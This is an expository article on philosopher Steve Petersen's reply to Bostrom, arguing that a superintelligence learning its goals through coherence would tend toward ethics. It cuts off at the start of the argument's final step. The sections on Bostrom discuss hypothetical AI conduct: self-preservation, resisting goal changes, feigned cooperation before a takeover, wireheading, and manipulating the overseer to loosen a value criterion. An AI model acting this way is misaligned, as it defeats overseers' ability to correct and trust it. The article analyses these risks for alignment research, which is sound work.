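# Steve Petersen's argument that superintelligence would tend to be ethical

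## Petersen and the risk argument he set out to answer

Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, argues that a machine far more intelligent than any human would tend to be ethical if its goals were at all complicated. Such a machine would have to use reasoning to understand its own goals, and he thinks this reasoning would lead it to respect the goals of others.

Petersen made his argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), a chapter published the following year in the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. In this literature, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. Petersen calls an agent "superethical" if its ethical reasoning exceeds ours by as much as the rest of its reasoning does. He put the chance that superintelligences will automatically be superethical at only about 30%.

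The chapter is a reply to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which persuaded many philosophers and technologists to worry that AI could cause human extinction. Petersen agreed that the problem deserved attention, but he thought the size of the risk also mattered, because donors were moving money into AI safety that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation, and too much caution could delay a friendly superintelligence that might end famine or cancer. So he played devil's advocate and tried to show that principles Bostrom already accepted lead to a better outcome than Bostrom expected.

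### Petersen's route into the subject

Petersen studied philosophy and mathematics at Harvard, then worked on a doctorate at the University of Michigan from 1996 to 2003. The title of his dissertation, *Belief-Desire Coherence*, also describes the central idea of the superethical chapter, that an intelligent agent adjusts its beliefs and desires until they fit together. He has taught at Niagara University since 2006.

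In his first paper on the ethics of AI, "The ethics of robot servitude" (2007), Petersen asked whether we may build robots that are persons and that want to serve us. He returned to the question in "Designing people to serve" (2011). It was an eccentric topic for a young philosopher, and in The 92 Report's podcast interview *Steve Petersen, From Improv to Philosophy of AI*, he remembers the robot paper as "a blot on my resume", though it also brought him requests to review early papers on superintelligence. Meanwhile he was working out a theory of patterns based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That project includes "Toward an algorithmic metaphysics" (2013), "Composition as pattern" (2019) and "Abstractions by patterns" (2026). The superethical chapter falls in the middle of it. In the chapter's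 sequel, *Machines learning values* (2020), he sketches how a machine might build one complex goal out of many simple ones.

Writing the reply to Bostrom changed the direction of Petersen's work. He told The 92 Report that he began with what he thought was a good response, but found as he wrote that Bostrom had already anticipated and blocked his objections. He has since moved into technical alignment research, which is research on how an AI could be both highly capable and friendly to human interests. In a 2023 newspaper column, *Time for a timeout on ‘horrors’ of A(lien) I(ntelligence)*, he wrote that he had been a techno-optimist for most of his life and that AI's transformative potential had drawn him to the field.

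Funders concerned with AI risk have paid for much of the time Petersen spends on this work. According to the March 2026 version of his CV, Survival and Flourishing funded an extra semester of sabbatical in 2021–2022. He then received grants to reduce his teaching from the Long-Term Future Fund (2022–2023), Nonlinear and the Center for AI Safety (2023–2024), Survival and Flourishing again (fall 2024) and Open Philanthropy (2025–2027). The sums are small by the standards of AI research. *Steve Petersen seeking funding*, an appeal a collaborator posted on the forum LessWrong, put the price of a course buy-out at $12,000 a semester. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, Petersen described his aim as widening the bottleneck between technical AI safety researchers and the parts of traditional philosophy that bear on their work. His recent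 talks fit that aim and include "Learning your one true utility" at an alignment conference in Berkeley in 2024 and "Agents that give a damn" at Carnegie Mellon in 2026.

### Goals, intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's argument depends on the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve another goal. Petersen illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero came to value its queen above its knights, but only because keeping the queen usually helps it achieve its final goal of winning. It will sacrifice the queen when doing so wins the game. In people the chain of goals tends to be longer. Someone might want money for a vacation, a vacation to relax, and relaxation to feel good, but most people can give little further reason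 for wanting to feel good.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which laid the groundwork for the book, Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is narrower than the everyday meaning, and such skill can serve any goal. John Danaher's *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) points out that we like to think wisdom and benevolence come with intelligence, but nothing in Bostrom's definition guarantees that they will.

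From here Bostrom reaches the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal. The name comes from geometry. If one axis of a graph stands for intelligence and another, at right angles to it, for final goals, then nearly every point on the graph represents an agent that could exist. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

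One natural objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is right, and that this discovery would move it to act rightly. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire already in place. If he was correct, the objection fails. But Bostrom does not rely only on Hume. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire for something else could override them, or an extremely intelligent agent might never form them. Similarly, even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a machine could be superb at means-ends reasoning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

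Bostrom had already conceded in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could do ethics better than human thinkers, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and evidence. His worry is that a machine could be good at moral questions without caring about the answers, and that whether it cares depends on how its designers set it up. Petersen tries to show that being good at moral questions and caring about the answers are linked, at least for machines that have to reason about what their own goals are.

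The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible "in principle", meaning which agents are logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply that any given combination of intelligence and goals would be easy to build. It also doesn't imply that all the combinations are equally likely. Someone could accept that an unethical superintelligence is possible and still hold that the superintelligences anyone is likely to build would mostly be ethical. Petersen's chapter is about likelihood, so he can disagree with Bostrom about the danger without refuting the thesis.

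### From strange goals to human extinction

The orthogonality thesis alone does not imply that a machine with an odd final goal would be dangerous. A machine that wanted only to calculate the decimals of pi might do so without harming anyone. Bostrom expects danger because of a further claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

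Bostrom describes five of these instrumental goals, and each would help the pi calculator. It will calculate more digits if it still exists tomorrow, so it has a reason to preserve itself. It will also calculate more if it keeps its final goal, so it has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. Greater intelligence would help it find faster methods, and better technology would let it run them on better machines. Finally, it can always use more matter and energy to build computers, including the matter and energy that people use and are made of.

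Giving the machine a modest goal doesn't obviously help. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop if it has nothing better to do and checking uses up nothing it cares about. Good behavior isn't reassuring either, because an agent that wants to compute digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that yielded more digits, then turn on them as soon as it expected to get more by destroying them.

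The last part of the argument, the intelligence explosion, is meant to show why people might be unable to remove the danger by switching the machine off. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. Once a machine is about as intelligent as a human, it can help design a more intelligent machine, which can design a better one still. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years, and that the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to thwart any attempt to stop it. Its final goal at that point would then shape the future.

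The best-known illustration, the "paperclip maximizer", comes from the same 2003 paper. Designers mistakenly create a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and it converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It bears people no malice. Petersen compares its attitude to the one builders have towards anthills on a construction site, and he adds that no one thinks this particular machine is likely. The example is meant to illustrate that an AI without our evolutionary history need not share any of our concerns.

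The argument is that a superintelligence that gained power rapidly and had an unlucky final goal would have instrumental reasons to take over whatever resources people depend on. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2022) observe that this requires the premise that a superintelligence is not necessarily ethical, since an ethical one would not ordinarily threaten us. The orthogonality thesis supplies that premise, but it shows only that a superintelligence could be unethical, not that it probably would be. Part of Bostrom's support for the stronger claim is that it is probably easier to build a machine that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

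### Why programmers cannot just write the values in

Suppose a programmer wants a superintelligence to promote human happiness. "Computer languages do not contain terms such as 'happiness' as primitives," Bostrom writes, so the programmer has to define the word. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition even in other abstract words, and such a definition would not be enough. Defining happiness as the enjoyment of our human potential, for example, would leave "enjoyment" and "potential" still to define. The programmer must eventually define everything in terms of things the machine can operate on, such as arithmetical operations and the contents of particular memory registers.

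A definition that falls short is dangerous because of what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, explains it as a case in which the AI does what you ask, but the most effective way of doing it is one you did not foresee and would hate. For example, an AI told to make people smile might paralyze their facial muscles into a grin. Bostrom allows that the AI may know its designers meant something else, but it would still pursue the goal they wrote because that is its final goal.

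In a passage that the reading group reproduced in *Superintelligence 20*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis compares Bostrom to the skeptics of the 1960s who doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could come from manipulating registers. If intelligence can come from such simple parts, Davis sees no reason to think an ethical point of view would be so much harder to produce. He has a point about definitions, since language models now use the word "happiness" competently and nobody wrote them a definition. But that is success in understanding the word, and Bostrom's difficulty is getting a machine to pursue happiness. The models also gained this competence through learning rather than explicit programming, and Bostrom himself recommends learning as the way to give a machine values.

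### What Petersen takes from Bostrom

Petersen accepts nearly all of this. He first applies Bostrom's lesson about happiness to the paperclip maximizer itself. He asks whether staples count as paperclips, and whether C-clamps do, or clips 20 nanometers long, clips so flimsy that they would snap at a touch, or clips in a simulated world. Showing the machine a sample and telling it to make more things "like this" leaves open which similarities matter, since the sample also has a history and some dust on it. And if a paperclip must have some chance of clipping paper, then a universe with no paper and no people contains no paperclips, and the maximizer is much less threatening.

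The example suits Petersen better than some of Bostrom's others would have. It is hard to raise as many questions about the digits of pi. Petersen concedes that a superintelligence with a goal simple enough to program directly would escape his argument, and that we "would still be in serious trouble". His case is about goals with some complexity to them, and he believes that this covers far more than human values. For those goals he lists five principles that he finds in Bostrom:

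1. Typical final goals are underspecified, as the cases of perverse instantiation suggest.
2. A machine with an underspecified final goal has to learn what that goal is.
3. The best way to learn it is to look for coherence among beliefs and goals.
4. A coherent agent's plans must be consistent with the final goals it will have later.
5. "Later" takes in copies and descendants of the agent as well as its own future self.

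Petersen adds his own claim that if coherence links an agent to those who come after it, it also links the agent to those who came before, who for an AI include the people who designed it.

Bostrom clearly holds the first two of the five, but Petersen infers the other three from Bostrom's preferred design for a learning machine and from some fairly tentative remarks about software minds that can copy and merge. Goal-content integrity can also work against Petersen's argument, because an agent that has already settled on a terrible goal has just as much reason to protect it, so the argument requires the reasoning to happen while the goal is still unsettled. Bostrom gives this some support when he suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are.

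It is hard to see how a machine could learn a final goal. Learning means correcting oneself against some standard, and if a machine corrects its final goal against a standard, that standard seems to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this problem Hume's dilemma, and he has to answer it before his argument can proceed.

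## How a machine could learn its own final goal

Suppose a factory owner tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. Before the machine can choose a plan, it has to decide whether staples count and whether a clip must be usable. Petersen thinks that in deciding this, it would be reasoning about its final goal. Hume's dilemma seems to show such reasoning is impossible.

### Hume's dilemma

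Instrumental goals are easy to learn because a machine can test whether they serve a further goal. A machine that mines ore to get wire can check whether mining produces wire, and try something else if it doesn't. A final goal serves no further goal, so the machine can't test it this way. The paperclip machine might stop valuing unusable clips. If it had a reason, such as that unusable clips help nobody, then helping somebody was already its real final goal and making paperclips was only a means. If it had no reason, the change was an accident, like one caused by a blow to the head, rather than learning. Either way, the machine hasn't learned a final goal. Petersen named this dilemma after Hume because it supports Hume's view of beliefs and desires.

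In *Machines learning values*, Petersen restates the problem in terms of feedback. To learn, a system needs an error signal, which compares how things are with how they should be. An instrumental goal like "gather the purple berries" is an instruction, but it also contains a hypothesis, that purple berries are good for you, which experience can show to be false. A final goal seems to be only an instruction, with no claim about the world that experience could correct.

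### Coherence as the standard

Yet people do seem to learn final goals. Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who first values money and later values good cheer, and most readers think he has changed for the better. We could say instead that Scrooge always wanted happiness and merely found a better way to get it. But as Aristotle noted, calling happiness the chief good is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. Petersen sees no sharp line between finding the means to a goal this vague and finding out what the goal is.

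This is the central idea of specificationism, a view in ethics on which some practical reasoning consists of making vague ends more precise. The view needs a standard for telling good specifications from bad ones that isn't itself another final goal. Petersen proposes overall coherence, which he considers "substantive enough to influence reasoning, but too formal to count as a goal". A goal that both demands and forbids clips under 20 nanometers long is incoherent, so part of it has to change. If a machine discovers that a certain alloy doesn't exist, it has to drop the goal of making clips from it. Goals also affect beliefs, since a machine that suspects stronger wire would make better clips has a reason to study metallurgy.

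Any belief or goal can be revised. Someone who wants grapes but believes they are out of reach can look for a ladder or stop wanting grapes. Which makes more sense depends on everything else the person believes and wants.

To make this less vague, Petersen borrows a model from Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt, who treat coherence as a "weighted constraint satisfaction problem". He compares it to planning the seating at a wedding. The planner scores every pair of guests on how well they get along and looks for the seating plan with the highest total. Suppose Ann and Bob score +5, Ann and Cara +4, and Bob and Cara, who are divorced, −8. Seating all three together scores 1, Ann with Cara scores 4, and Ann with Bob scores 5, so Cara goes to another table even though she and Ann like each other. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's model, the guests are beliefs and goals, and there are only two tables,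 one for those the agent accepts and one for those it rejects. Finding the best plan quickly becomes impractical as the number of guests grows. A hundred guests can sit at ten tables of ten in more than 10^85 ways, so a planner or a machine usually has to settle for a good approximation.

Appealing to coherence only partly resolves Hume's dilemma. In the 2020 paper, Petersen grants that we could call maximal coherence the agent's "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal". If so, every learner has something it can't learn, as Hume's dilemma implies. Petersen can accept this because a fixed goal of being coherent leaves open nearly everything we would ordinarily call a final goal, including whether paperclips have to be usable. Bostrom similarly describes his own value learner as a machine that keeps one goal and changes its beliefs about what that goal is, which Petersen is willing to call learning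 a final value.

A more serious problem is that coherence alone can't choose a goal. Petersen says that no agent could seek "pure" coherence, because there must already be something to make coherent, such as a desire for food or for images of paperclips. A follower of Hume could reply that these starting desires and their weights are the real final goal, and that the reasoning only works out what they imply. This doesn't defeat Petersen's argument, since he only needs the machine not to know the answer in advance. But it puts much of the responsibility for the outcome back on whoever chooses the starting desires.

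### Bostrom's value learner

Petersen reads Bostrom's preferred design, AI-VL, as a coherence reasoner. Bostrom adapted it from a proposal by Daniel Dewey. Most designs of this type start from one utility function, a rule that gives every possible world a score. AI-VL considers many utility functions, estimates how likely each is to be the correct one, and scores each world by the weighted average:

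Û(w) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(w) · P(ν(Uᵢ) | w)

Here w is a possible world, and Uᵢ(w) is the score that the candidate utility function Uᵢ gives it. The symbol ν stands for the "value criterion", the test a utility function must pass to be the right one. P(ν(Uᵢ) | w) is the probability that Uᵢ passes the test if w is the actual world.

Suppose the paperclip machine has two policies to choose from. Policy A makes 1,000 clips too flimsy to use, and policy B makes 100 good ones. The machine is considering two utility functions. U₁ counts every clip, and U₂ counts only useful ones. If p is the probability that U₁ is correct, and U₂ is the only alternative, then:

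- A scores 1,000 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 1,000p
- B scores 100 × p + 100 × (1 − p) = 100

B wins when p is below 0.1, and A wins when p is above 0.1. So a machine that is 85% sure that only useful clips count will still make the useless ones, because it can make so many more of them. The result also depends on the relative scale of the two utility functions. If U₂ gave each useful clip 20 points instead of one, B would win until p reached about 0.69. The formula doesn't determine p or the scale, so both have to come from the value criterion or from whoever sets up the candidates.

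Bostrom's example of a value criterion is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. Petersen notes that a machine with this goal would have little incentive to harm us while it worked out what the envelope says, since it would think that harming us probably violates the instructions inside. Another possible criterion is "do what humans would find most rewarding", which the machine would have to infer from people's behavior and what they say about themselves. Researchers call this approach inverse reinforcement learning. But nobody knows how to specify a detailed criterion that a machine could apply and its designers could control, and Bostrom calls AI-VL "wildly computationally intractable". Petersen concludes that the design mostly replaces the problem of specifying a final goal with the problem of specifying a criterion for one.

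### Wireheading and thinkful wishing

A more common way to train a machine is reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward signal for certain inputs and learns to get as much reward as it can. Bostrom objects that such a machine learns only instrumental values, because the reward remains its final goal throughout. It also has a reason to cheat. A machine that gets its reward from seeing piles of paperclips could tape a photograph of one to its camera or, if it understood its own design, feed the image data directly into its circuits. This is called "wireheading", after experiments in which scientists ran electric current into the reward centers of mouse brains.

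Bostrom prefers machines that keep their estimate of what the world is like separate from how they score it. Such a machine scores a world with many paperclips above a world with many pictures of paperclips, so it has no reason to substitute pictures for paperclips. Petersen suspects that the problem will return in another form. Even a superintelligence can't track every particle, so it has to describe the world in simplified terms, and it will choose terms that suit its goals. He sees only "a fine line" between simplifying that description to achieve a goal more efficiently and simplifying it so that the goal seems closer.

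All of this resembles wishful thinking, in which we adjust our beliefs to match our desires. A machine that can revise its goals could also adjust its desires to match its beliefs. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", a term he worked out with the philosopher Eric Lormand. People do it when they decide that the grapes they can't reach are probably sour.

AI-VL is open to thinkful wishing if the machine can influence its own value criterion. Suppose the criterion is whatever the factory owner says counts as a paperclip. The machine earns 100 points for making 100 good clips, but it can earn 1,000 if it can persuade the owner to count flimsy ones. Petersen cites Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who studied a hybrid of value learning and reinforcement learning and showed that a standard version has an incentive to manipulate its evidence in favor of a more easily satisfied utility function.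 They proposed a fix but worried about how generally it would apply. A criterion in a sealed envelope is safer in this respect because the machine can't change it, but its author can't correct a mistake in it either.

### Many rewards, one goal

Petersen builds his own proposal on an old puzzle about frogs. A small metal ball flies past a frog, and the frog snaps it up. Perhaps the frog mistook the ball for a fly, or perhaps it was only trying to catch small, dark, moving things and made no mistake. Nothing in a simple frog's behavior settles which description is right.

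Petersen follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that the more a creature can sense and do, the fewer goals could explain its behavior. If the frog also needs to sense warmth before it snaps, "small dark thing" no longer explains its behavior. If it can smell and hear its prey, remember what it has caught, and leave for a better pond when someone keeps throwing metal balls at it, then "fly" is by far the best explanation of what it is after.

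Petersen suggests doing the same for goals. A machine that gets a reward only from the sight of paperclips might want paperclips or pictures of them. If it also needs the feel of wire passing through its intake and the tinkling of clips landing on the pile, it more plausibly wants paperclips. He calls such agents "miktotelic", from the Greek for "blended goal". He thinks humans evolved in roughly this way. We evolved rewards for eating, sex and caring for children, which on average lead to reproduction, rather than a single goal of reproducing. The example is also a warning, since people have found ways to enjoy the rewards without reproducing.

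Blending goals means trading them off. Petersen illustrates this with Howard Raiffa, an expert in decision theory who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. According to a well-known story, the philosopher Ernest Nagel told Raiffa to apply his own theories, and Raiffa answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact Raiffa and his wife did score ten objectives. Then they acted for a week as though they had made the decision, to see how they slept. Petersen reduces the ten to three and makes up some scores:

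| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Simple total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard scores higher on two of the three objectives, but Columbia has the higher total, and either can come out ahead depending on how the objectives are weighted. Petersen points out that we agonize over such choices because we think some ways of weighing our objectives are better than others. He takes this as a sign that the objectives add up to some further value, such as happiness, that we don't fully understand. This doesn't quite follow, because people might agonize just as much if their objectives conflicted and there were no right way to weigh them.

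The idea is easier to defend for a machine, because its designers choose the rule that combines the rewards. For instance, they could require a steady feel of wire but only an occasional look at the pile, with a steep penalty if either signal stays low for too long. With enough signals and constraints, even a superintelligence couldn't calculate the best course of action exactly, so it would have to look for shortcuts. A very good shortcut would be to find one thing in the world that tends to produce all the signals together. If the signals were smiles, laughter, contented sighs, reports of happiness and certain brain scans, that thing might be human happiness. Petersen says only that this "may be (may be)" what would happen.

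The machine's own reward circuitry also produces all the signals together. In a footnote to "Superintelligence as Superethical", Petersen concedes that multiple rewards are less likely to help if the machine can redesign itself and short-circuit them internally. This is a serious limitation because Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be able to do this.

Petersen thinks the most obvious difficulty is what he calls the recipe problem. Nobody knows which simple rewards, in what mixture, would produce a machine that truly pursues a complex and friendly goal. Finding the mixture by trial and error would be dangerous, because the first error with a superintelligence might leave no chance to try again. Even if people knew how to produce any goal, they would still have to decide which one to give the machine. For this he suggests starting the machine with simple responses that match our judgments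 about particular cases, such as an aversion to violence, and letting it look for the principles that best unify them.

### Patterns and compression

Petersen admits that "coherence" needs specifying. In footnotes to both papers, he says he now leans away from Thagard's model and towards the minimum description length principle, which comes from the same mathematics as his work on patterns.

That mathematics is algorithmic information theory. Its basic measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a particular string of ones and zeros on a given computer. A very short program can print a million ones in a row, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can print the outcomes of a million coin tosses. For Petersen, data contain a pattern if some program can produce them from fewer bits than it takes to write them out.

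Minimum description length is a more practical relative of this idea. It uses a two-part code, made up of a rule and the corrections needed to recover the data from it, and favors the rule that gives the shortest total. Suppose people have sorted 1,000 objects into paperclips and other things. Listing their verdicts takes 1,000 bits. Suppose also that the rule "bent wire that can hold paper" agrees with all but ten verdicts. It takes about 10 bits to give the number of mistakes and 78 bits to identify the objects the rule gets wrong, so the rule shortens the total if we can state it in fewer than 912 bits. A more elaborate rule that made only two mistakes would need about 29 bits of corrections, so it would be better only if its extra clauses took fewer than 59 bits.

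This is one way to make coherence precise, because it penalizes complicated principles and exceptions to simple ones. But it measures only how well a set of statements fits together. If a machine wants something it doesn't have, the measure doesn't determine whether it should change the world or stop wanting that thing. A machine that cared only about short descriptions could shorten its own by giving up any goals that made it longer, which is thinkful wishing again.

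The same mathematics might help with abstraction, which means ignoring some details to highlight what things have in common. If there were an objective standard for good abstractions, a machine would have less room to choose flattering ones. In *Toward an Algorithmic Metaphysics* (2013), Petersen looks for such a standard in a toy world, a ring of cells that are each either filled or empty. A stretch of cells counts as an object if it is compressible, if splitting it up would not shorten its description, and if it isn't part of a larger stretch that is just as simple. So 10,000 filled cells in a row are an object, and so are the first 10,000 binary digits of pi. Side by side, they are still two objects, because describing them together is no shorter than describing them separately.

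He defines a property in much the same way, as a set of objects that is simple compared with its members. The paper proves one small theorem about these properties. It uses the idea of an algorithmic sufficient statistic, which for an object x is a set S that contains x and satisfies

K(x) = K(S) + log |S| + c

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, |S| is the number of members in S and c is a constant. In other words, describing the set and then saying which member is x takes no more bits than the shortest description of x, apart from the constant. The set captures everything systematic about x, and the position within the set is just detail. Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, developed the general theory of such summaries. Petersen proved that if S is a sufficient statistic for one of its members, and no larger set that includes S is as simple, then S is a property by his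 definition. He suspected a deeper connection but couldn't prove it, and he came to doubt one version of it.

*Composition as pattern* (2019) applies the idea to ordinary objects. Petersen argues that things make up a whole when they form a pattern, which explains why there is a table and a person called Robin but no combined object, the "table-Robin". The theory doesn't always match common sense. When Petersen described an early version to the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, van Inwagen pushed two quarters together and asked whether he had just made a new thing. Under Petersen's theory he had, but Petersen replied that van Inwagen was in no position to object, since his own theory implies that there are no quarters.

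What counts as a pattern also depends on the computer. For any finite string, someone could rig a computer to print it from a single bit of input. Petersen answers this by using a small computer with nothing built in. He adds that creatures of the same species have similar brains and so will agree about ordinary objects, and that any creature that evolved in a harsh environment will probably notice the things that matter there. But an AI belongs to no species and didn't evolve, so these points give less reason to expect that it would divide up the world as we do. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed that many kinds of minds learn similar abstractions. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of his work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, formalized several of his proofs but criticized his research agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment.

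Petersen hopes that his work on patterns will be relevant. He gave a talk called "Abstraction for AI alignment" in 2024, and his chapter "Abstractions by patterns" appeared in 2026 in a book he co-edited on Dennett's theory of patterns. The 2013 and 2019 papers are still far from showing how a machine could learn its goal. They deal only with objects at a single moment, and the 2019 paper sets artifacts aside because what makes something an artifact probably includes its history or its function. Paperclips are artifacts, so the theory can't yet settle whether something has to be usable to count as a paperclip.

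## From coherent goals to ethical ones

A machine that learned its final goal by looking for coherence could still end up with a terrible one. Some philosophers in a tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant deny this. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues that being an agent with a consistent policy for acting is enough to make one ethical. Petersen doesn't rely on this view because he takes seriously Allan Gibbard's objection that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula, an emperor who wants as much suffering in the world as possible.

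Petersen thinks coherence leads to ethics only when combined with certain "arcane but crucial beliefs" that any superintelligence would have about where one agent ends and another begins. The rest of his argument has four steps.

### 1. Goals must cohere over time

Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday, although when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone. He has no false beliefs. Parfit took the case to show that some final goals are irrational. Perhaps the goal of turning people into paperclips is irrational too. Bostrom replied that such a man could still be excellent at means-ends reasoning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

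Petersen answers with Hortense, a character the philosopher Sharon Street invented to fill in the details of Parfit's case. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anesthetic. But she knows when Tuesday arrives she will be horrified and cancel. So she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the appointment, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. To Petersen, she looks more like someone who changes her goals twice a week than like someone with one odd goal. Bostrom thinks agents have an instrumental reason to stop their goals from changing, so by his standard Hortense is a bad instrumental reasoner.

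That standard, goal-content integrity, holds up fairly well in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, which uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligence called Sia would probably do if her desires were random. Suppose Sia will have to choose between two prizes, a and b. If she keeps her present desires, she will take whichever prize she prefers. If she changes them, she will certainly take a. The three possible outcomes are that she keeps her desires and gets a, keeps them and gets b, or changes them and gets a. If each is equally likely to be her favorite, she will keep her desires two times out of three. Gallow expects the same effect in many other decisions, but not all, and considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals.

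*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author who posts online as Rhyss, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to keep their goals at all. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day but not on the second, when she no longer wants the wall to be blue, so she never neglects a goal she has at the time.

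A critic in the paper's discussion thread on LessWrong replied that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up a necessary means to it. Another commenter expressed the disagreement in symbols. Let V_t be the agent's values at time t, and s_t the state of the world at that time. An agent might try to maximize either of these sums:

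Σ_t V_now(s_t)  or  Σ_t V_t(s_t)

An agent that maximizes total future utility as measured by its present values will resist changing those values. If it instead measures the utility of each moment by the values it will have at that moment, it would readily swap its goals for easier ones. Rhyss agreed that a superintelligence might turn out to be the first kind of agent, but denied that instrumental rationality alone would make it so.

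If the paper is right, Petersen can't get his first step from Bostrom's principle. He can still get it from coherence, since Hortense's plans clearly conflict with each other whether or not we call her instrumentally irrational. But the step rules out only agents whose goals conflict. Street, who was defending indifference to future Tuesdays, described a creature that could have it coherently because its strange evolution makes it calm about pain every Tuesday. Petersen agrees that this creature is coherent, because it avoids distress all week. The step also wouldn't rule out a machine that wanted paperclips every day of the week.

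### 2. Agents can share a goal without sharing a body

Software agents could switch bodies, duplicate themselves, swap memories and download skills. Bostrom suggests that a population of them might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons. For some purposes, he suggests, it would be better to count "teleological threads", which are series of agents, or stages of agents, united by a goal. Suppose a machine plans a task and then splits into two copies, one of which does the task. There may be no fact about whether the planner and the worker are the same machine, but this makes no difference to achieving the planner's goal as long as the worker shares it. Petersen calls later members of a thread successors and earlier ones predecessors.

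Petersen thinks this goes a long way towards ethics, because a central challenge of ethics is to see other people as on a par with oneself. Parfit and Thomas Nagel had both tried to extend our concern for our future selves to other people. The standard objection is that sacrifices for others aren't compensated. Someone who saves for retirement gets to spend the money later, but someone who gives it to a stranger doesn't. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental", and he could not see how to prove that it shouldn't affect what a person ultimately aims at. Petersen admits that Sidgwick's view is hard to dislodge for humans, who each have their own body. He thinks software makes this much easier, because if a program can be a person, copying the program shows that there is no sharp line between persons.

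But all the copies of a paperclip maximizer share the goal of making paperclips. The machine could treat a thousand of them as itself and still not care about people. If a shared goal is what makes the copies one agent, then people, who have other goals, remain separate from it.

Petersen replies that a machine still learning its goal does not belong to a definite thread. Its potential predecessors may be working out their goals too, in which case there is no fact yet about which machines share a thread, and "there are just a lot of goals". The argument therefore depends heavily on how unsettled the machine's goal is, since a machine could be unsure whether staples count as paperclips but quite sure that its goal has nothing to do with the welfare of herring.

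### 3. Coherence also runs backwards

The third step is Petersen's own addition to Bostrom's principles. A machine that designs its successors to pursue its goals will realize that its predecessors designed it to pursue theirs. Petersen concludes that finding out what they wanted is highly relevant to learning its own goal, and is "maybe the same thing". Its human designers are among those predecessors, and he thinks their being made of carbon makes little difference. The machine can guess why people would or wouldn't want more paperclips, so it will make useful paperclips.

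The weakest step in Petersen's argument is the one from wanting loyal successors to obeying one's predecessors. A machine wants loyal successors because they will serve its goals. That reason doesn't extend to obeying its predecessors, which would serve their goals instead. It is similarly coherent for a woman to write a will controlling what her children do with the house while ignoring her grandfather's wishes about it.

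Humans are a counterexample of sorts. Evolution shaped us to reproduce, but Petersen says in his 2020 paper that reproduction is "only the goal nature imperfectly designed us to achieve". He adds that the things we find rewarding suggest at least as strongly that our goal is happiness. People who learn that their appetites evolved to promote reproduction don't usually decide they ought to have more children.

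A defender of Petersen could answer that designers, unlike evolution, have intentions, and that the machine received its goal as an instruction, so the normal response to any unclarity is to find out what the designers meant. But this answer works only if the machine already has the goal of doing what its designers meant. Its designers would have to give it that goal, because coherence doesn't supply it. Bostrom's machine that paralyzes faces into grins may know what its designers had in mind and still not aim to do it.

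According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 9*, Bostrom thinks we might predict a superintelligence's motives from the goals its designers gave it or from the motives of its "ancestors". That gives us a reason to expect some resemblance between the machine's motives and theirs, but Petersen's argument requires a stronger link, in which the machine itself has a reason to care what its ancestors wanted.

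### 4. Everyone's goals count

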